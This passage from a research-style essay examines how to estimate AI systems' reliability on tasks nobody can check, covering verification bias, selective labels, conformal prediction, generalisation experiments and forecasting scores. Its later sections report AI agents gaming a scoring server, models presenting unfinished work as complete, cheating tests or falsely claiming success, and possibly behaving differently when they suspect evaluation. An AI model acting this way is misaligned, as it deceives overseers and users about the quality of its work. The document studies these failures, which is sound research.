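The company could avoid the assumption by choosing at random which outputs to check. Suppose it picks 300 of the 1,000 this way, checks every one however much work that takes, and finds 285 right. The accuracy of the whole batch is then 95 percent, to within about 2.5 points, since 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 300) ≈ 0.025. Random selection takes no account of whether an output is right, so the checked outputs differ from the others only by chance.

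Statisticians call data missing at random when the process that hides some outcomes does not depend on what the outcomes are. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible. Scientists perhaps agree on it only for ideal randomised experiments, and even then researchers must follow up every subject. If the company's experts cannot settle 20 of the 300 outputs they draw, and 266 of the other 280 are right, reliability in the sample lies between 89 percent, if all 20 are wrong, and 95 percent, if all 20 are right.

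An audit therefore helps when checking takes a lot of work but not when it is impossible. It suits a company with too much code for its engineers to read in full. If nobody could check the company's 700 unchecked outputs, a random sample of 300 outputs would include about 210 of them, and the range would again be about 70 points wide.

Randomly assigning outputs to several checkers can still narrow the range when each can settle outputs that the others can't. In Manski's example, the records of three clinicians place their patients' chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If all three groups have the same chance, it must lie in all three ranges, which means between 0.5 and 0.6. A company could assign outputs at random to three reviewers with different expertise and combine their ranges in the same way. The combined range would be at least as wide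 as the share of outputs that none of the three can settle.

### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors met this problem when measuring the accuracy of medical tests. They need a biopsy to know whether a scan has detected cancer, but they mostly biopsy patients whose scans look abnormal. The resulting error is called verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction for it in 1983.

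Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a case of 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, which suggests a sensitivity of 91 percent. The Begg–Greenes correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients in each row to everyone in that row. It estimates about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans (two thirds) and 50 among the 400 with normal scans (one eighth). The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57 percent.

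This is the reweighted estimate again, with the scan result as the only feature. It is valid only if nothing else influenced who had a biopsy. It also depends heavily on a few patients. The corrected sensitivity is 77 percent if the 40 biopsies on patients with normal scans found two cancers, and 87 percent if they found one. An estimate of an AI system's reliability is likely to vary as much when an audit finds only one or two errors in a type of output that makes up most of the unchecked work.

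Researchers often missed the bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found unrecognised verification bias in 26 percent, and a later review of 112 studies in major journals found the bias in 54 percent.

### Selective labels

Who gets checked can depend on a test result, as in medicine, or on a person's decision, often made for unrecorded reasons. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that defendant, so it is hard to evaluate an algorithm that recommends releasing people whom judges detained.

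D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty at a lending company. Repayment records showed who was right when a loan officer approved an application that the AI system would have refused, but not when the officer refused one that the system would have approved, because no loan was made. Officers may also notice things about applicants that they never write down, so two applicants with identical files may have different chances of repaying. The first condition for reweighting then fails.

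De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. For instance, if every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, overlap fails and there are no outcomes to reweight.

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial solution called contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers. A researcher takes the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, then has the algorithm detain the riskiest of them until its release rate equals that of a stricter judge. The outcomes of the remaining defendants are on record, so the researcher can compare the algorithm's failures with the stricter judge's. Researchers still cannot use the method to evaluate releases that the lenient judges refused.

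In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) randomly assign which cases come with AI advice. As D'Amour explains, this design identifies exactly how much the advice improves the human's decisions. It gives only bounds on how well the AI system would perform alone, because nobody knows what would have happened in cases that the human refused and the system would have approved.

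The relationship between evidence and outcome can even reverse between tested and untested patients. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG) which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The training data covered only patients whom doctors had chosen for an invasive test. Each model's score was the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among tested patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478 among untested patients, all below chance. The outcome for untested patients had to be a stand-in, major cardiovascular events within 30 days, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. But a poor stand-in alone would tend to push scores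 towards 0.5, not below it.

The reversal happens because doctors are good at choosing whom to test. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG, and 100 of them have a disease that an ECG does not show. Doctors test 90 of these 100 because of their symptoms, and 45 of the other 900. Then 90 of the 135 tested patients are ill, or 67 percent, compared with 10 of the 865 untested ones, about 1 percent. If 40 percent of patients with an abnormal ECG are ill and doctors test nearly all of them, a model trained on tested patients will learn that a normal ECG means a higher risk of disease than an abnormal one. Models that Schubert and colleagues trained only on forms of the disease that show up on an ECG did not show this reversal, and scored between 0.680 and 0.709 on untested patients.

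### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that seems to promise a guarantee for any model, however poor. It replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one at least, say, 90 percent of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the basic version for a model that assigns a probability to each possible answer:

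1. Collect n questions with known answers that the model did not see in training.
2. Score each question as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so that a high score means a bad miss.
3. Choose an error rate α and find the threshold q, the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores run from lowest to highest. With 500 questions and α = 0.1, this is the 451st score.
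4. For a new question, include every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. A bad model produces large, uninformative sets, but they still contain the right answer at this rate. The probability is an average over questions, so the sets may miss the right answer more often on hard questions and less often on easy ones.

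The guarantee requires the marked questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. Here they are not exchangeable, because the marked questions differ systematically from the new one, which nobody can mark.

Even small departures from exchangeability can matter. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) kept the questions and the trained models the same and changed only the numerical precision of the computation and the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads probability over possible answers. On a multiple-choice benchmark with a target of 90 percent, the sets contained the right answer 90.2 percent of the time when the settings matched those used for the marked questions, and 63.9 percent on average when they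 differed. The paper restores the guarantee by finding a threshold for each setting and using the largest. This requires marked questions in every setting, and there are none for tasks that nobody can check.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) adapts conformal prediction to cases where the mix of questions changes. It weights each score by the new frequency of that kind of question divided by the old frequency. These weights are the w(x) of the reweighted estimate, so the method depends on the same two conditions. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues gave more weight to marked questions that resemble the new one, and got more reliable prediction sets when the subject changed.

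### Why training makes the first condition doubtful

In the medical and legal examples, someone chooses what to check after the work is done. With AI, whether answers can be checked also affects how good the system becomes. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. For mathematics and code, a program can often mark the answers and compute the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that such rewards are powerful where answers can be checked externally, but that subjective tasks still need human preferences, which are a noisier signal.

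The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, a claim he calls "verifier's law". In his view, the best tasks for training have solutions whose quality everyone agrees on and checks that are fast, run on many answers at once, track quality closely and rank better answers above worse ones. Wei expects AI to be much stronger on verifiable tasks, creating a "jagged edge". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), likewise considers verifiability the best predictor of what AI can learn to do well.

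If they are right, checkability is a cause of correctness. Two tasks may have the same subject, length and apparent difficulty, and the system may still do better on the one where developers could reward correct answers. Adding checkability to the list of features doesn't solve this, because the checked outputs include no uncheckable tasks, so the second condition fails.

In the company's example, suppose the system is right on only 60 percent of the unchecked complex outputs, instead of the 80 percent measured on the checked ones. The reliability of the 700 is then 71 percent, not 85, and more checks on checkable outputs would not reveal the difference. The staff can still work out how large the gap would have to be to change their decision. If they need 75 percent reliability, they can accept the outputs as long as the gap lowers overall reliability by no more than about 10 points. They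 have to judge whether a gap that small is plausible, and experiments on how well skill transfers to harder tasks offer some evidence. The gap could be small, since a model may learn general habits of careful reasoning from the tasks it can practise.

The 95 percent may also be too high even for the checked outputs, because many automatic checks, like the range check on cosines, let some wrong outputs through. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives public unit tests for code as an example. If the company's checks catch four out of five wrong outputs, the 15 failures imply about 19 errors, and reliability on the checked outputs is nearer 94 percent.

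A more capable system could learn to take more care on tasks where errors would be noticed, since it is often obvious from the question whether anyone can check the answer. Its record on checked tasks would then be weak evidence of its reliability on the rest.

The company would learn more about its uncheckable outputs from a random audit of outputs that are slow to check than from thousands of answers marked by a program. Wei's conditions favour checks that take seconds and run in bulk. A check that takes a specialist two days is of little use as a training reward, but an auditor can still use it. The company would still be assuming that slow-to-check and uncheckable outputs are equally reliable, but training would give it less reason to doubt this than if it relied on program-marked answers.

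## Experiments on whether reliability carries over to harder tasks

Researchers can't directly measure how much worse a system does on uncheckable tasks than on checkable ones, but they can simulate the situation. They take tasks with known answers, hide those answers from whoever supervises the system, and grade the results at the end.

### Stand-ins for uncheckable tasks

The simplest stand-in for tasks no one can check is a set of questions with withheld answers. Researchers might train a model on school-level science questions and test it on university-level ones, using the answers to the university-level questions only for scoring.

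Sandwiching experiments use human participants and a task on which the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then grade it. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a version of it in 2022. Their participants, who answered difficult exam and reading questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, did much better than the assistant alone or people working without it.

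A third source of questions is research that finished after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. Researchers know the results, but the model cannot have read about them. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) suggests giving AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) the notes, meeting records and code from a finished project and measuring how well they continue it. It also suggests using older models, because more research has finished since their cutoffs.

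| Stand-in | Who cannot check during the experiment | Who marks the results | How real uncheckable tasks may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld answers | The model or person supervising | The researcher, with an answer key | People chose questions that they could answer |
| Sandwiching | Non-experts | Experts | The experts may be fooled too |
| Research finished after the cutoff | The model and anyone working with it | Later researchers | Some questions never get settled |

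All three experiments need someone who can check the answers. Applying their results to a task no one can check requires assuming that the drop in reliability from easy to hard checkable tasks predicts the drop from checkable to uncheckable ones.

### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much a model loses if its trainers can supply correct answers only to easy questions. They used four sets of questions, including school science, university science and general-knowledge trivia, and sorted them by seven measures of difficulty, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Their measure, the supervision gap recovered, compares three versions of a model on the same hard questions:

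supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

The share of the gap between the "untrained" and "hard" scores that a model recovers is (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained). "Easy" and "hard" are its scores on hard questions after training on easy or hard ones, and "untrained" is its score on them without either. Suppose a model gets 50 percent of university questions right without extra training, 70 percent after training on university questions and 66 percent after training on school questions. Training on school questions therefore recovered (66 − 50) / (70 − 50), or 80 percent, of the gap.

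Hase and colleagues usually found values between 70 and 100 percent, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and several training methods. The lightest method only put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. They suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is. Easy data could work better than hard data when hard answers cost more to collect or contained more mistakes. They cite evidence that physicists who have doctorates or are studying for them get up to 40 percent of sufficiently specialised questions wrong.

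A model with a high value can still be less reliable on hard questions than on easy ones. In the example, the model recovers 80 percent of the gap but gets a third of the university questions wrong. Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell on harder questions by all of their measures. A user who judged the model's accuracy on university questions by its accuracy on school questions would therefore overtrust it, even if training on easy questions had worked perfectly.

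They also saw signs that the benefit shrinks when the jump in difficulty is large. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, looked at this more closely, with a different definition of difficulty. They collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is at the same time. For a model of ability θ and a question of difficulty β, the method assumes

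P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

so a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance, and one whose ability is 2 units higher has an 88 percent chance.

Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty. They trained seven models on one level at a time and compared each model's scores on the other nine levels before and after training. The benefit of training faded with distance from the training level. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions on many academic subjects, models trained on the easiest level improved on neighbouring levels, but their performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the range, sometimes below their scores before training. Results varied by benchmark, and on grade-school mathematics the benefit carried over moderately in one family of models and hardly at all in another.

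The two studies differ partly because they sorted the questions differently. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty were only weakly related to which questions models got wrong. The strongest correlation they found was 0.56, between answer length and difficulty for models in one mathematics benchmark. In MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for models. If many questions that are hard by a human measure are easy for a model, generalizing from easy to hard questions will look easier than it is.

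The experiments by Kordi and colleagues also have weaknesses. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and a tenth of the smallest benchmark is only about 76 training questions, which may be too few to teach anything general. But their point about difficulty matters for estimating reliability by type of output. A company that sorts its outputs into "routine" and "complex" is using a human measure of difficulty, and the system may fail on quite different outputs from the ones people consider complex.

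### Weak supervisors and strong models

With a system more capable than its overseers, the people supplying the training answers will make mistakes too. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated this at OpenAI by letting a small model supervise a large one:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
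2. Train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. Its score is the ceiling.

The measure is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

where "weak" is the small model's score and "student" is the score of the large model that learned from it. If the small model scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap. A value of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher.

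When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 outperformed it, typically recovering about half the gap between the smaller model's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct answers. With an extra training term that rewarded confidence in its own answers, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap. It did much worse on reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and no method worked in every setting.

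Burns and colleagues give two reasons the experiment may be easier than the real problem. Future models will probably be good at imitating human judgements, including mistaken ones, whereas GPT-4 may have been poor at imitating a small model's errors. GPT-4 was also trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, and no such text will exist for skills that no human has.

Hase and colleagues noticed a limitation of this measure. It compares the student with its weak teacher, but a large model may already beat the teacher before any training. If the large model in the example would have scored 75 percent untrained, the teacher's labels added nothing, yet the performance gap recovered is still a half. The supervision gap recovered, which uses the untrained model as its baseline, would be 0. Computing either figure requires the correct answers.

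### AI agents working on the problem

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this research problem to nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. A teacher model with half a billion parameters taught a student model with 4 billion to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

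The agents' methods carried over to other tasks to varying degrees. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team tried two of the methods on new subjects. The best one scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results on code worse. The team also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger production model, but the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

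The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs to see which worked. The scoring server allowed unlimited submissions, so agents could learn a correct label by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. The team caught these tricks and disqualified the entries.

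For mathematics and code, the researchers had set aside questions that were harder or came from another source. These should have exposed shortcuts, but some methods that exploited patterns in the training data scored well on them too. This weakens the case for trusting a system on uncheckable tasks just because it did well on both easy and hard questions. The easy and hard questions may share a pattern unrelated to the skill being tested, and an uncheckable task may lack that pattern.

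More recent agents have done well on a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and flattery of the user. Their best methods beat the ideas of 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. All ten problems are well characterised, meaning that somebody can measure whether a method works.

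### Passing the tests and doing the job

In another kind of experiment, experts review work that a program has already graded. In *Research Update* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects without seeing the tests that the original human programmers had written. Its code passed all the tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that the projects could not accept any of them without changes. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. The staff estimated that fixing a passing submission would take 26 minutes on average, compared with the roughly 80 minutes per task that the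 original programmers had needed.

That was a small sample, and METR's staff did not maintain the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a much larger study. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software problems, and a PR (pull request) is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written them.

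To check the reviewers' consistency, METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers approved 68 percent of these. METR therefore divided the approval rate for AI-written changes by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent approval gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. After this adjustment, the reviewers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automated ones, and roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to code that did not fix the problem.

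Automated tests can also be too harsh, as OpenAI points out, because programmers write them to check one particular change and they may reject a correct solution that works differently. To look for such cases, METR had reviewers examine some AI-written changes that had failed, covering 27 problems. The reviewers found a valid solution among them for only one problem.

A 24-point gap would be too large for the company in the earlier example, which could accept unchecked outputs only if they were at most about 10 points less reliable than its estimate. But METR's figure may not apply to the company. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

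METR's data give no clear sign that the gap closes as models improve. The reviewers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but the difference is barely significant and mostly disappears if one counts only models that were the best available when they came out. Some of the progress was in quality that the tests do not measure. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

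### Overselling and cheating

The METR reviewers could see the faults once they looked. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes work where the faults were found much later, if at all. In 2026 he used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult tasks, many of them hard to check, and reports that the models often left parts undone, stopped early and presented the result as complete. When given a small project to reproduce a published paper and run further tests, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, the model usually admitted that it hadn't.

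Having another copy of the model review the work helped only to a limited extent. Reviewers tended to miss cheating unless Greenblatt told them what kind to look for, and sometimes missed it even then. Their ratings could also be misleading, because runs that cheated and exaggerated looked better despite achieving less. Greenblatt suspects this behavior comes from training on tasks that are hard to grade, where a model is rewarded for appearing to succeed.

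This is one person's experience with an unusual way of using the models, and Greenblatt says the same faults would be rarer in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. Such cases also make it hard to tell whether a model lacked the ability or misrepresented its work. Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that these problems would be much smaller within a year on tasks of comparable difficulty, but thought it very likely that something similar would persist on work where experts disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the task.

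Developers can test for this kind of dishonesty without judging difficult work by setting tasks that have no honest solution, so that every claim of success is false. Bowkis and colleagues quote two results on impossible coding tasks from the developers' own reports. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of attempts. The two figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest.

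The rate also depends on the instructions. According to a blog post, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, telling the model not to cheat cut the rate from 45 to 12.5 percent for Opus 4.7, but only from 45 to 37.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.6.

These rates don't carry over directly to uncheckable tasks, because most of those are presumably possible. But they show what a model may do when it can't succeed and a program is marking the result. A user with an uncheckable task often can't tell whether the system is in that position.

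### Whether a model behaves the same when tested

Using any stand-in means assuming that the model treats it like real work, but a model may be able to tell the difference. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI research agent that writes a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models can also pick up clues that a human reviewer would not think to look for.

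If a model suspects in 90 percent of tests that it might be under evaluation, this alone would not show that it behaves differently as a result. To judge how much the tests reveal about ordinary use, we would also need to know how often it suspects this during real work. If it does so nearly all the time in both settings, the suspicion gives it no reason to behave differently between them. But if it does so in 90 percent of tests and only 5 percent of real tasks, good behaviour in the tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

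The worry that test results won't carry over to use is greater for honesty and effort than for ability. A model that cannot solve a problem in a test won't be able to solve it in use either, but a model may be less careful in use than in the test.

### The argument over transfer

Researchers disagree about what these experiments imply for tasks that nobody can check. One view is that training on more and more kinds of checkable tasks will produce skill that carries over to the others. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this view to a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The experiments give it some support. Burns and colleagues found that strong models could do better than the labels they learned from, and Hase and colleagues found that easy examples were often enough to bring out skill on harder questions. Models also write well, although no program can grade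 an essay as it can grade arithmetic.

Bowkis and colleagues don't accept writing as an example of skill carrying over from mathematics or code, because models could have learned to write from human ratings. People may struggle to define good writing, but they recognise it fairly reliably, so their ratings make a usable training signal. The disputed cases are what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and which people systematically misjudge. One example is deciding how much a set of experiments reveals about whether a new AI system is safe. Training on human ratings of these tasks would teach a model to repeat the raters' mistakes.

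Developers could instead train a model on a related task that they can mark, called a training proxy. Suppose they want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since they can check those predictions. The tasks seem close, and a model that predicts well may have learned a lot about what makes models honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model may only have learned to predict bad tests. To find out, the developers would have to judge the experiments it designs, which they could not do in the first place. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that nobody can directly measure how well a skill generalises to a task whose results nobody can evaluate.

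This argument doesn't show that the skill fails to carry over. Amodei's prediction and the objection of Bowkis and colleagues could both be right. People who trusted a system on uncheckable tasks would then be correct as often as they expected, but without good grounds for their confidence. The objection matters most where a mistake would be serious and there is no second try. For a task that is easy to repeat, it may be enough that the skill has usually carried over in the past.

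Supporters of the first view could strengthen their case by predicting how large the gap will be in each new stand-in. If they trained a model only on tasks that a program can mark and correctly predicted its score on tasks that experts mark, across many subjects and several generations of models, their prediction for a task that no expert can mark would be more believable. The evidence so far is less consistent. The agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on code, and nobody seems to have predicted the difference.

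Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. People could get better at judging difficult tasks directly, for example by breaking them into parts that are easier to check. Or researchers could learn enough about how generalisation works to predict when it will happen, by studying models' internal workings as well as their scores. Researchers would still need to test such a theory on tasks that people can check, and applying it to other tasks would mean assuming that the same mechanism operates there.

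## Judging trust by outcomes that arrive later

In a reply to Greenblatt's account of AI systems overselling their work, one reader argued that much of what is hard to check now will be easier to check later. Nobody can assess a strategy memo on the day an AI system writes it, but six months later people can see whether its predictions came true and how decisions based on it turned out. The reader added that developers already get some of this evidence, such as complaints that arrive weeks after a conversation, and could get more if the AI suggested a date for checking what had worked. But the reader conceded that waiting doesn't always help, since experts may still disagree after two years about whether a plan for AI safety research is any good.

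This suggests another definition of calibrated trust, in which trust held now is calibrated if it matches the share of outputs that later events show to be right. This is the usual condition, except that the answers arrive later, so nobody can know today whether their trust will meet it. The best available guide is a record of earlier predictions that events have already settled, and using it assumes that the new predictions resemble the old ones.

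### Scoring probabilities

Weather forecasters have worked this way for a long time. The usual way to mark a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score is

(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Suppose the evidence gives a supplier a 70 percent chance of delivering on time. The forecaster can state that figure or a different one:

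| Stated probability | Score if on time | Score if late | Average score expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening and states a probability p, the expected squared error is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which equals 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². This is lowest when p is 0.7, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The share of correct yes-or-no calls is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who says 0.51 and one who says 0.99 get the same mark.

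Calibration alone can also mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1 percent chance of becoming pope, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict who will win. Another gives five front-runners 10 percent each and everyone else 0.5 percent, and one of the five wins. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, since 20 percent of the 10 percent forecasts came true, but more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks them correctly, averaging 0.0099 for the first and 0.0085 for the second.

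In the 1980s, the statistician Philip Dawid developed the idea of judging forecasters on the sequence of their forecasts. The forecaster states a probability, the outcome arrives, and the forecaster moves on to the next question. An assessor compares the forecasts with the outcomes without needing to know how the forecaster reached them, which makes the approach attractive for AI systems whose workings nobody can follow.

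Dawid also asked for calibration within groups of forecasts, not only over the whole sequence. Suppose it rains every second day and a forecaster says 50 percent every day. The forecasts are calibrated overall, but it always rains on the day after a dry day. In Dawid's test, the assessor can pick out any group of forecasts, using only what was known before the outcomes, and check whether the forecasts match the frequencies there. For an AI system, an assessor might pick out all the questions about elections, or all those on which the system disagreed with the experts. The reference-class problem remains, because the assessor still has to choose the groups.

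### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose a user wants to know whether a source is right 90 percent of the time or only 80. The user wants at most a 5 percent chance of crediting an 80 percent source with being better than that, and an 80 percent chance of recognising a 90 percent source. The standard formula for the number of outcomes is

n = ((1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) / (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 83

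With 83 outcomes, the better source should get about 75 right and the worse one about 66. Distinguishing a source that is right 90 percent of the time from one that is right 85 percent of the time takes about 280 outcomes, more than three times as many.

Collecting 83 outcomes is easy when questions settle in a week, but if they take ten years, a user who asks all 83 today can't do the calculation until 2036. By then developers will have replaced the system many times, and the record will be of a model that nobody uses.

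The formula also assumes that the outcomes are independent, and outcomes from the same decade rarely are. One war or financial crisis can settle dozens of questions. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation ρ, then n outcomes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 83 outcomes are worth about 16, and even a million would be worth no more than 20. A user would need forecasts from several separate periods, which for ten-year questions means waiting for decades.

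Correlated questions also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that in 2024 forecasts many 2025 events that depend on who wins the American presidential election. An honest system averages over both results. A system that treats one result as certain will do very badly half the time and very well the other half, so the top place on a leaderboard with many entries tends to go to a system that gambled and got lucky.

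Early results don't remove the need to wait, because they can make an accurate system look wrong. Suppose a system correctly gives each of 100 events a 10 percent chance of happening within ten years. After two years, about two of the events have happened. The other 98 could still happen, so every settled question has settled as "yes", and the system looks far too cautious. A fair interim score has to include the open questions and compare two events in 100 with the number the forecasts implied for the first two years.

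### AI systems against the best human forecasters

AI systems now have long records on questions that settle within weeks or months. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that uses only questions still open when forecasts are submitted, so no system can have seen the answers. At first, AI models did worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Earlier that year, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, it had extrapolated that AI would catch up in November.

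The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically because the AI systems answered different questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions, and the AI systems can't see the people's forecasts. When a question resolves "yes", the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability to the professionals' (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best AI systems trailed ten professionals by 20 points. On a single question, a gap that size means the AI team gave the actual outcome about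 57 percent when the professionals gave it 70. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap was 1.25 points over 99 questions by spring 2026. By summer it was 0.26, which corresponds to 69.8 percent against the professionals' 70.

Both 2026 gaps could be due to chance. The margin of error in spring ran from a lead of almost 5 points for the professionals to a lead of more than 2 points for the AI team. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system in the summer tournament. In Metaculus's separate summer competition, which is open to the public, AI systems held five of the top ten places on 20 August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds such systems.

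On short-range questions, then, a user has good reason to trust the best AI systems about as much as the best people. It is less clear how far this extends to questions nobody else has considered, because some of the systems' skill may come from copying other people's forecasts. On about half of ForecastBench's questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, which reflects what people are willing to bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market price. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 did worse than the price and none did better. The superforecasters and the top AI system came closest to beating it. The benchmark's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering "50 percent" scores 50, and repeating the price would have scored about 71.

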